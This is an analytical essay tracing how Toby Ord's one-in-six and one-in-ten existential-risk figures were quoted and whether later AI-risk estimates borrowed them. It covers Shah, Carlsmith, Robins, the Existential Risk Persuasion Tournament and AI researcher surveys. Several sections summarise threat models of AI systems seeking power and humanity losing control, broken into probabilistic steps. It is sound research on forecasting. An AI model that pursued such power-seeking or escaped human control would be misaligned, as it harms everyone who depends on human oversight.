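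In an earlier post, Alexander also changes what the AI figure covers. Scene Wiki's *Toby Ord*, an index of passages from the blog, reproduces a sentence in which he has Ord putting "the risk of extinction from building AI too fast" at 10 per cent. Ord's estimate isn't limited to extinction, and it covers unaligned AI however quickly people build it. In the same sentence Alexander describes Ord as standing in for "the broader existential-risk-quantifying community", which he may have meant only as shorthand but which presents one person's guess as the view of a field.

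### How the wording changed

These are the main versions in order of date. All eight credit Ord.

| Date | Source | Wording | Qualifications that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2020 | Chivers | "about a one in six chance that we won't" | Correct definition, earlier in the review |
| 7 March 2020 | Wiblin and colleagues | "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century" | None in the passage |
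| 2 April 2020 | University of Oxford | "the chance we don't get through the next hundred years" | Period; partial definition later |
| Spring 2020 | AlterNet | "(very rough) one in six chance of experiencing an existential catastrophe" | Outcome, period and roughness |
| About 2021 | Lowy Institute | "a species-ending event in the next century" | Period |
| 2023 | Astral Codex Ten | "a 16% total chance of extinction by 2100" | None in the passage |
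| October 2023 | Stern | "chances of 'existential catastrophe' for our species during the next century" | Outcome in the text but not the headline; period; order of magnitude |
| May 2026 | Australian Treasury | "such a catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the coming century" | That it is "one estimate" |

How carefully the estimates are worded seems to depend more on the writer than on the number of years since the book. Two of the loosest versions in the table appeared in launch week, and Stern was more careful in 2023 than Leigh had been in 2021.

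Leigh's two versions also cover different periods, though both put the risk at one in six. "The next century" meant roughly 2021 to 2121 when he wrote for the Lowy Institute, and "the coming century" meant 2026 to 2126 when he gave his lecture. Five years make little difference to a guess this rough, but a writer who repeated the phrase in 2040 would be including twenty years that Ord never considered. Leigh cites a 2024 work by Ord as well as the book, but the citation alone doesn't show whether Ord still held the same estimate.

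None of the eight passages mentions that Ord's one in six already allows for the response he expects, and none describes it as a forecast of what happens if people do nothing. But several writers go straight from the number to a call for action, so readers will naturally assume that the action would lower the risk from one in six. This mistake makes Ord sound less worried than he is, because he guessed one in three for a world that mostly ignores the risks. Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" makes him sound more worried than he is, but nothing suggests that the two mistakes cancel out.

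A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Precipice book review*, mentions both numbers but gets the assumption wrong in the other direction. The reviewer writes that one in six assumes "radical collective action by humanity", which would make it the best humanity can hope for. Ord assumed only the action he thought likely, and he believed a serious effort could reduce the risk much further. The reviewer also defends the numbers by pointing to the book's long appendices of expert analysis, although Ord had tried to keep his own guesses separate from such material.

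### Machine-written reference pages

Some reference sites make strong claims about the figures' influence. According to Longterm Wiki's *Toby Ord* page, his estimates "became foundational anchors for AI risk discourse and resource allocation decisions". EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* page has the same wording, and the text also appears at a third address. The Longterm Wiki and EA Crux Project pages give the one-in-ten figure as a 10 per cent chance of "AI-caused extinction this century", which changes both the outcome and the period of Ord's estimate.

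The page cites no grant, survey answer or later estimate to support the claim. Its table lists each estimate's impact on the field, but the entry for AI, "Became standard anchor", only repeats the claim. Few published grant rationales contain any probability, so they also give the claim little support. The claim is more plausible for public discussion, but the site's confident wording is not evidence of that.

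The data behind the Longterm Wiki page help explain its quality. They include a field called "llmSummary", presumably because a large language model wrote the summary, which describes the page as offering "limited original analysis". The page has a quality score of 41 and was last updated on 29 January 2026. It is a useful example of how summaries restate Ord, though the three copies count as only one example. Short summaries can avoid errors of this kind. An interactive mind map of Ord's book gives his estimate in a single line, as "roughly one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century", and only the period is slightly wrong.

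In a 2021 post that Scene Wiki reproduces, Alexander wrote that work like Ord's attempt to calculate the risk of every kind of disaster "ultimately led to" almost $50 million of biosecurity spending by Open Philanthropy between 2014 and 2019. All of that spending came before *The Precipice*, so the book's table of estimates cannot have caused it. Alexander may still be right about the wider research, since Ord and others had been discussing these risks for years.

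### Whether repetition changed anyone's estimate

Stern suggested that one in six is an effective figure whether or not it is accurate. One in 100 might feel small enough to ignore, he wrote, and one in three might cause panic or sound like raving, while one in six has "the right sort of psychological impact". He offered this as an opinion and cited no experiment.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on what people think, from five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, and participants thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority. One in six, or about 17 per cent, is more than three times the first number but only a little over half the second.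 So even people who fully accepted it as the chance of extinction would, by their own standard, typically rank something else at least as highly. Stern may still be right that the one-in-six figure gets their attention.

The median of 5 per cent also suggests that most Americans had not adopted Ord's figure. It is higher than the results of the older American surveys that 80,000 Hours had cited, the highest of which works out at about 2 per cent over a century. The difference doesn't show that press coverage raised anyone's estimate, because the surveys asked different questions and other events in those years, including a pandemic, could have affected the answers. Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people thought it was to prevent extinction, though people's estimates of its probability might be easier to change.

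Stern knew Ord's figures well and still rated AI much lower. Alexander, who called Ord someone he trusts, had previously put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33 per cent, more than three times Ord's figure, which covers more outcomes than extinction. He lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent because of the tournament. He also considered a compromise in which people act on the experts' view but keep their own estimates unchanged, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Leigh wrote that he had come to see catastrophic risk as a vital issue after entering parliament, but he did not say that a number persuaded him. His 2026 case for spending on prevention does not depend on the one-in-six estimate, because it uses an economic model that justifies large sums for even a modest risk.

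Aird's account of his own views remains the best evidence that Ord's figures changed anybody's mind, and he got the figures from reading the book. None of the press coverage comes with a similar account from a reader. Researchers could test the effect fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the same article with odds of one in six, odds of one in 60 or no odds, then asking for their own estimates afterwards and again a month later. If the one-in-six group's estimates stayed higher than the one-in-60 group's, the number itself would be responsible.

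The press has also quoted risk estimates from people other than Ord. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) calls the phrase, short for "probability of doom", "suddenly mainstream". He cites a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent. That may remind readers of Ord's one in ten, though Hubinger's figure is a minimum and covers only human extinction. The sentence Harford quotes gives neither a source nor a derivation, so it doesn't show whether Hubinger borrowed the figure or reached it independently.

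## Individual estimates that fall near one in ten or one in six

Several people besides Hubinger have published estimates near Ord's and explained enough of their reasoning for a reader to apply the five tests. One gave his estimate before Ord's book came out, and another helped Ord write it.

### Rohin Shah's one in ten

In August 2019, seven months before *The Precipice* came out, three interviewers asked Rohin Shah how likely it was that AI would go well by default, without further safety research. Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, answered "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". He worried that 90% was too confident because nobody can predict the future, but it still felt closest. AI Impacts published the interview as *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) on 31 October, so the implied one-in-ten chance that AI would not go well can't have come from Ord's published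 table.

The summary above the transcript describes the 10 per cent figure as Shah's guess before he took other researchers' opinions into account. He didn't reach it by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. He was optimistic mainly because he thought AI would probably improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways first and researchers would fix the causes. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent.

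Ord and Shah knew each other. A reader who discussed the interview with Shah mentioned that Ord thanks Shah in the book's acknowledgements, and Shah said he had talked with Ord in person about how to phrase such estimates. Shah could have heard Ord's figure before August 2019. He could also have influenced Ord, because Ord based his 20 per cent estimate for losing control partly on how hopeful alignment researchers were, and Shah was one of those researchers.

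Shah was talking only about AI systems that pursue goals other than people's own, and he later asked AI Impacts to add a note explaining this. People still reported the figure loosely. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a forum post about the interview, found the 90 per cent described as the chance that things go well, the chance that AI systems will be safe, and the chance that they won't cause human extinction by working against people, which is a much narrower claim than the first.

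After Ord's book came out, Shah compared his own estimate with Ord's. Shah's one in ten assumed that longtermists took no action. He supposed that their action would halve the risk, which gave one in twenty, or very slightly more if AGI arrives this century, because people would have less time to prepare. Ord's figure given AGI is one in five. Shah concluded that the two estimates differed by a factor of four, which he didn't consider much when both were so uncertain.

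| What the estimate assumes | Shah | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermists take no action | 10% | No figure for AI |
| Neither condition | 5%, later about 9% | 10% |
| AGI arrives this century | Slightly above 5% | 20% |

Ord's and Shah's estimates of 10 per cent are in different rows. Ord guessed that the total risk would double in a world that mostly ignored it. If the risk from AI also doubled, his figure in the first row would be 20 per cent, twice Shah's.

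The later 9 per cent comes from the same exchange. Shah realised that he was very pessimistic about a sudden jump in AI capabilities and should add about 5 points to his no-action estimate and about 4 to the other. A no-action estimate of 15 per cent fits what he had told the interviewers if he gave such a jump a one-in-twelve chance:

1/12 × 70% + 11/12 × 10% = 15%

So Shah's closest estimate to Ord's, on comparable terms, came while he was discussing Ord's numbers. Ord may have influenced it, but Shah gave a separate reason for changing his estimate. He also admitted that he had anchored his later guesses heavily on a previous number, his own one in ten from 2019.

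### William MacAskill's lower estimate

Shah warned against taking his 90 per cent too seriously, and said he might have answered 80 or 95 on another day. He gave MacAskill as an example of how misleading such numbers can be. Their estimates differed widely, but after they talked, Shah thought they agreed about most of the considerations and differed mainly in how to combine them. He expected to have more in common with MacAskill than with a random safety researcher who also said 90 per cent.

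If Shah is right, comparing two people's estimates is not a reliable way to tell whether they reasoned alike. Grouping estimates by size would place Shah with the stranger and apart from MacAskill.

MacAskill put the total existential risk this century at 1 per cent, so his estimate for AI alone can be at most a tenth of Ord's one in ten, although he presumably knew Ord's arguments as well as anyone. A search limited to estimates near one in ten would miss his and make Ord's circle look more united than it was.

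### Joseph Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy contains the most detailed separate derivation of a figure near Ord's. He estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. He divided the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

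| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
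| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The first two steps multiply to 52 per cent, almost the same as Ord's 50 per cent for something more intelligent than humanity, although Carlsmith has a nearer date and a less demanding kind of system in mind. The disagreement is in the other four:

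0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

Ord's corresponding figure is 20 per cent. In 2021 Carlsmith thought the technology was about as likely as Ord did, but that a catastrophe, given the technology, was about half as likely. Ord's longer period explains part of the gap between their totals. If such systems were certain to become affordable eventually and Carlsmith's estimates for the other five steps stayed the same, his total would rise to 7.9 per cent.

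Before writing his report, Carlsmith had worked on *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI at one in ten. *Carlsmith CV* lists a job as Ord's research assistant for the book from autumn 2017 to summer 2018. He joined Open Philanthropy in September 2018, according to its staff profile, *Joseph Carlsmith*.

Carlsmith first published half of Ord's figure, which is the best evidence that he didn't copy it. He knew the one in ten well and could easily have adjusted the steps in his own estimate to match it. But his errors may still be correlated with Ord's, because he had learned much of the subject while working for him. By the formula for correlated estimates, the two together are worth 1.3 independent estimates if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and only 1.1 if it is 0.8.

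The revised figure is harder to judge. Carlsmith's note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed. He could have doubled the result without changing any of them much. Raising the two 65s to 75, the 80 to 92 and the two 40s to 46 gives

0.75 × 0.92 × 0.46 × 0.75 × 0.46 × 0.95 ≈ 0.104

Adjustments of this size could come from new evidence about AI or from a feeling that 5 per cent was too low, and an outsider couldn't tell which. By the third test, then, the 5 per cent estimate is independent, but the estimate above 10 per cent can't be classified. Shulman and Thornley cite the second estimate, which is also the one that matches Ord's.

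Carlsmith's framework can lead people to estimates far from his own. Reviewers of his report reached estimates about six orders of magnitude apart, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. At that ratio, if the highest estimate were 50 per cent, the lowest would be 0.00005 per cent.

### A contest entry that reached 6 and 12 per cent

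The contest entrants criticised Carlsmith for estimating the risk of only one kind of disaster. They preferred to start with the total risk of catastrophe from AGI and divide it among the different kinds, so that a high estimate for one would leave less of the total for the others.

They took their starting figures from Metaculus in May 2023. Forecasters there gave a 38 per cent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. These multiply to about 17 per cent. To get a figure that assumed AGI by 2070, the entrants divided by the 65 per cent chance of AGI that they took from Cotra's model of AI timelines:

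0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 0.26

Cotra's model gave more than 65 per cent, so dividing by the exact figure should give a lower result. The calculation also assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 would follow the arrival of AGI by 2070, although some might follow a later arrival. For both reasons, 26 per cent is an upper limit on what these inputs imply.

The entrants then divided the 26 per cent among sixteen scenarios, covering every combination of intense or mild competition between developers, fast or slow improvement in AI, one dominant system or several, and aligned or misaligned systems. For each scenario, they guessed how often people would lose control of the AI and how often humanity would fail to recover. In total, they estimated that 22 per cent of the catastrophes would be unrecoverable losses of control and another 23 per cent would be unrecoverable catastrophes of other kinds, such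 as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made more likely.

0.26 × 0.22 ≈ 0.057

0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.060

Together these make about 12 per cent, but that total is not directly comparable with Ord's one in ten. It assumes AGI by 2070, and half of it comes from disasters in which people still control the AI, some of which Ord may have counted under nuclear war or pandemics. The 5.7 per cent for loss of control should instead be compared with Ord's 20 per cent, and is less than a third of it. Without the assumption about AGI, the estimate for loss of control falls to about 3.7 per cent, compared with Ord's 10 per cent.

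The outcome and period also differ. The entrants say they follow Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, but Ord requires a dystopia to be permanent, while they count one as unrecoverable if humanity has less than a 50% chance of escaping it within a thousand years. A stricter definition would lower their estimate further.

They thought their total compared well with other estimates, including one of 12 per cent that they derived from Metaculus by multiplying the same 17 per cent by a 68 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 per cent of people. Because both figures start from that 17 per cent, they were bound to be fairly close. Unlike their total, the Metaculus figure isn't conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Dividing it by 0.65 as well gives 18 per cent, which no longer matches their total.

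The entrants acknowledged that they didn't know how the Metaculus forecasters had reached their answers. Some of those forecasters had probably read Ord. But the 5.7 per cent estimate rests on its own premises, and nothing suggests that the entrants aimed for his figure.

### Liam Robins's 17.42 per cent

Robins, a blogger in Washington, DC, has published his probability of doom several times, and the total has changed considerably while his argument has stayed nearly the same. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) used a list of eleven claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. Shapira argues that anyone who expects AI to be safe must accept at least one of them. Robins left the last claim out of his calculation and merged two others, which left nine probabilities. He updated these in August 2026.

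| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
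| An aligned superintelligence would bring peace | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence would spare people | 1% | 1% |

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives 42.22 per cent as the result of the updated claims. His probabilities produce exactly this total if the calculation goes as follows. The chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05 per cent. Given that, the chance of an AI that is dangerous and tries to take over is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 50.49 per cent. It succeeds unless people stop it, and then causes doom unless it spares them. In all the other futures with superhuman AI, there is still a 20 per cent chance that peace fails:

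0.9405 × (0.5049 × 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.4951 × 0.20) ≈ 0.4222

About 9 of the 42 percentage points come from the last part, in which the AI is harmless or aligned. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI wouldn't include most of those futures, so his 10 per cent is best compared with about 33 per cent.

Robins did not adopt 42 per cent as his final answer. He noted that superforecasters, in a 2026 survey, gave a median of only 0.88 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2050. He trusted them more than himself, though not completely, because they had badly underestimated AI progress before. He gave their figure a weight of 60 per cent and his own 40:

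0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Robins openly deferred, in the strict sense, to the superforecasters, and his 2026 post doesn't mention Ord. He also mixed two outcomes, since the survey asked about any AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

He called the 60 per cent weight largely arbitrary and noted that he could have averaged the estimates logarithmically. In 2025 he had given the superforecasters a weight of 80 per cent. These choices matter much more than most of the nine claims do:

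| Weight on superforecasters | Averaging probabilities | Averaging the logarithms of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

Robins published an estimate of 17.42 per cent, which is near Ord's one in six. If he had used the same weight as a year earlier, his estimate would have been near Ord's one in ten. Either result would have looked like support for Ord, but Robins was estimating the risk from AI, which Ord put at one in ten. Ord's one in six is his total for all existential risks. Adding Ord's other risks to Robins's figure would give a total of about 25 per cent.

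The effect of such choices is even clearer in Robins's earlier figures. In June 2025 he published 2.76 per cent, soon revised to 3.38. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* lists a moment near the end of their debate when Robins changed his adjustments and raised his estimate from about 3 per cent to 8. Throughout, he put the risk at 31 to 38 per cent based on the claims alone. He explained in 2026 that this result had "seemed far too high", so he had reduced it more than tenfold to allow for past false prophecies of doom and the apparent calm of forecasters and AI insiders. One reader of the 2025 post suspected that Robins would have chosen different adjustments if the claims had given a different total.

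If Robins had kept the adjustments from the 3.38 per cent version, his new answers to the nine claims would have raised his estimate to only about 4.1 per cent. The rest of the increase came from his decision to trust other people less.

### How much room the steps leave

An author with a total in mind can reach it by choosing reasonable-looking probabilities for each step. In a chain of six steps, an average of 68 per cent per step gives a total of one in ten and an average of 74 per cent gives one in six, and hardly anyone can tell those two averages apart when judging an event that has never happened.

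The number of steps matters just as much. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, eight steps give a combined probability of 17 per cent and ten give 11 per cent. A sceptic can always lower the estimate by splitting a step, while someone more worried can raise it by merging steps or adding another route to disaster. Shah reached both 1 and 8 per cent this way in his reply to Fodor.

Estimates based on historical data have the same problem. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI, such as the rise of humans, the invention of other threatening technologies and the sale of defective products. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which events he used and how he combined them. The top of that range matches Ord's total, but quoting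 it alone would omit that the same source also supports a figure more than a thousand times lower.

Even a single comparison leaves a lot of choice. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff began with a standard neutral assumption about the chance of extinction and updated it on the fact that none had yet caused one. After n harmless cases, that method puts the chance for the next at

0.5 / (n + 1)

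The same history gives about 6 per cent when counted as seven broad categories of invention and 0.6 per cent when counted as eighty separate inventions. These figures are close to the two ends of the range he reports for this comparison.

He also found that the case for worry is strongest for people who rely on what humans have done to other animals. Ord's 20 per cent rests on the same comparison, so others who start from it will tend to reach a high figure without borrowing his.

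Having this freedom doesn't mean anyone abused it. Carlsmith and the contest entrants knew Ord's work, and their calculations produced a lower risk from unaligned AI than his estimate. Robins is the only one who describes changing a result because it felt wrong, and he moved it far below Ord's figure. To rule out the suspicion of abuse, an author could publish the steps and their probabilities before multiplying them, or let someone who disagreed choose the steps.

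The table gives a verdict on each estimate under the five tests.

| Estimate | Date | Outcome | Condition | Period | Derivation | Known contact with the book | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 10% | August 2019 | Extinction caused by misaligned AI | Longtermists take no action | Not stated | Reasons, but no steps | Ord thanks him in it | Independent by date; measures something else |
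| Shah, 5%, then about 9% | After the book | Catastrophe caused by misaligned AI | None | Not stated | Adjusts his own 10% | Discussing it at the time | Own inputs; Ord may have influenced it |
| MacAskill, 1% | About 2020 | Existential catastrophe, all causes | None | This century | None considered here | Longtime colleague of Ord | No match |
| Carlsmith, 5% | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | None | To 2070 | Six steps | Research assistant on it | Independent, but from Ord's circle; half his figure |
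| Carlsmith, over 10% | May 2022 | Same | None | To 2070 | New total only | Same | Cannot be classified |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, 6% | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control | AGI by 2070 | To 2100 | Metaculus figures and sixteen scenarios | Uses Ord's definition | Independent; under a third of Ord's 20% |
| Same entry, 12% | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe of any kind involving AGI | AGI by 2070 | To 2100 | Same | Same | Independent; wider outcome than Ord's |
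| Freitas-Groff, up to 1 in 6 | 2023 or later | Extinction caused by AGI | Superhuman AGI exists | To 2070 | Past events | Cites it | Independent; top of a very wide range |
| Robins, 17.42% | August 2026 | Doom from AI | None | AGI by 2040 | Nine claims, then 60% weight on superforecasters | None in the post | Independent of Ord; defers to superforecasters; AI only, so no match for one in six |

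## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most survey respondents don't explain their estimates as Carlsmith and Robins did. Surveys can still help detect borrowing, because researchers can compare groups that know Ord's figures well with groups that mostly don't. If his one in ten influences people's estimates, answers from the groups that know it best should be closer to 10 per cent and to each other than answers from other groups, because people who would otherwise say 1 per cent should go higher and those who would otherwise say 50 per cent should go lower.

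The test is rough because people who know Ord's figures have usually also seen the arguments for worrying about AI, and many of them read the book because they were already worried. Either could make the groups differ even if the figures themselves had no effect.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. She probably swapped the two numbers, since her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts came from several fields, including AI and nuclear weapons.

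Participants made their own forecasts, then refined them over four stages by arguing in teams. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the winners, the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the others would forecast, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

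By "catastrophe" the institute meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and by "extinction" a world population below 5,000. These are the final medians for 2100, with AI specialists as the experts in the first two rows:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord's nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | None |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
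| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | None |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The similarity between the experts' 12 and 20 per cent and Ord's one in ten and one in six is misleading, because the tournament's catastrophes include disasters from which humanity could recover. The extinction rows are closer to what Ord estimated, though extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe.

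Even people close to the tournament have misquoted its figures. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, at one point told the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that the medians for extinction caused by AI were 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes. Hadshar, comparing the results with earlier estimates, lists Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005 per cent, but Fodor gave 0.0005 as a proportion, which is 0.05 per cent.

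### What the participants had seen

About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective-altruist meetup. The full tournament report gives these figures, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote them. The experts as a group had probably seen Ord's estimates more often than the superforecasters had, although attending a meetup does not mean someone has read *The Precipice*.

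During the tournament, though, both groups could apparently see his one in ten. A participant commenting on Hadshar's post recalled that the documentation for the AI question mentioned Ord's 10 per cent and Carlsmith's similar estimate. Another commenter, citing page 132 of the full report, listed the earlier estimates it gave:

5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%

The list resembles the AI section of Aird's database without its two highest entries, both 33 per cent or more. No estimate on the list is above one in ten.

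The superforecasters therefore had access to Ord's estimate, and their median was still about 26 times lower. The estimate may have raised their answers, but nobody knows what they would have said without the list.

Four of the seven entries on the list are 5 per cent, so if participants did anchor on it, Ord's figure was not the obvious anchor. The commenter who counted the entries asked whether it was a coincidence that the AI experts' median was close to 5 per cent. They suspected that experts were reluctant to move far from the published numbers, and that superforecasters noticed that most of these came from effective altruists and might share a bias.

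The participant who remembered Ord's 10 per cent also suggested that many people treated it as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it, for fear of seeming even crazier. The participant had put extinction from AI at 22 per cent. If Ord's figure worked as a ceiling, it would have held down the highest estimates without raising the low ones. It can't have been a firm ceiling, since among experts and superforecasters combined, excluding a few answers of exactly zero, one in twenty gave 37 per cent or more.

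A third commenter remembered some deference to the literature and to group averages, and thought that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own probabilities. Participants who did this calculated their own estimates, but they all relied on Carlsmith's choice of steps.

### Testing the whole table

Ord published estimates for many causes, so the test can cover risks other than AI. If his estimates influenced the experts, their answers should be close to his on those risks too.

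| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

For AI and engineered pathogens, the experts' medians are each about three-tenths of Ord's estimate, while the superforecasters' are much lower. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if exposure to Ord's figures influenced the forecasts. But it might also appear if Ord and the experts agreed completely and thought that only three in ten existential catastrophes would be extinctions.

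The nuclear estimates fit neither explanation. The experts' median is more than five times Ord's estimate, even though theirs covers only extinction. The superforecasters, who had less contact with effective altruism, came much closer to his figure. An expert who copied Ord's table would have written 0.1 per cent or less.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on the size of the risks. This is wrong for AI and nuclear war. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but the median AI risk estimate is about five times the median nuclear estimate among both superforecasters and experts.

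A general difference in outlook explains the results better than copying Ord's estimates does. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Karger suggested to Rodriguez that this might reflect beliefs about how fragile the world is. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will give high estimates for most causes, regardless of Ord's figures.

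The comparison has two weaknesses. A different set of specialists answered for each cause, and the 42 per cent is for all the experts combined, so the nuclear specialists may have had less contact with effective altruism than the AI specialists. The institute also left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked about them afterwards in a single survey, without the rounds of argument.

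That later survey also shows how participants' estimates break down. Among those who took it, the median expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 per cent, or 6 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters gave 0.225 per cent and 1 per cent. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrived by that date, the medians would imply these chances of its arriving:

Experts: 2 / 6 ≈ 33%

Superforecasters: 0.225 / 1 ≈ 23%

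Medians don't divide exactly like this, so the results are only a guide. But they suggest that both parts of the experts' estimates are well below Ord's 50 per cent and 20 per cent, though the experts' second part covers only extinction.

### Four months of argument

The institute designed the tournament to test whether experts and superforecasters would persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

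So the final medians mostly reflect views people had formed early on. This makes a cascade during the tournament unlikely, but Ord could still have influenced people before it. Someone who accepted his figure in 2020 and stuck to it in 2022 would have looked the same as someone who had worked out that figure alone.

Participants gave less flattering reasons for the lack of movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions and that it stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Others remembered careless answers, including an estimate that fewer than a hundred more people would ever live. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

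The participants who best guessed what experts would say gave estimates further from Ord's than the rest did. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.24 per cent among the AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, and 0.088 per cent among the equivalent superforecasters. The first group had only five people. Reciprocal scoring could have made published figures more influential, because it gave participants a reason to look up what experts had said. Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. People who mostly talk to others with similar estimates may come to think that everyone shares them.

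A smaller follow-up shows how a match with Ord can come from people who all disagree with him. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people worked together on the question. Those concerned about AI, all of them experts, put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The average of the two is

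(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%

The simple average of the two figures is almost exactly one in ten, but it describes neither group. Their geometric mean is about 1.5 per cent. A newspaper that reported only the simple average would make the result look like strong support for Ord.

Karger told Rodriguez that these participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views converged very little. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome within a thousand years were also similar, at 30 and 40 per cent respectively. Much of the dispute was about whether the danger would come this century, which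 a question with a single end date can't reveal.

The tournament's short-range questions help only a little in choosing between the groups. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were too low, but predicting AI's capabilities is a different task from predicting whether it will cause human extinction.

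### Machine-learning researchers

The best-known surveys on the subject draw on a much larger group, many of whom have probably never heard of Ord. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

The first edition of the survey was run before *The Precipice* came out, so answers from before and after the book can be compared. That edition was the source of the 5 per cent that 80,000 Hours used for the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. The median answer was still 5 per cent in 2022, two years after the book, and about 5 per cent in 2023. If Ord's figure had spread widely among AI researchers and influenced their estimates, the median should have moved towards 10 per cent, or towards 20 per cent, since researchers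 were assuming that human-level AI would arrive.

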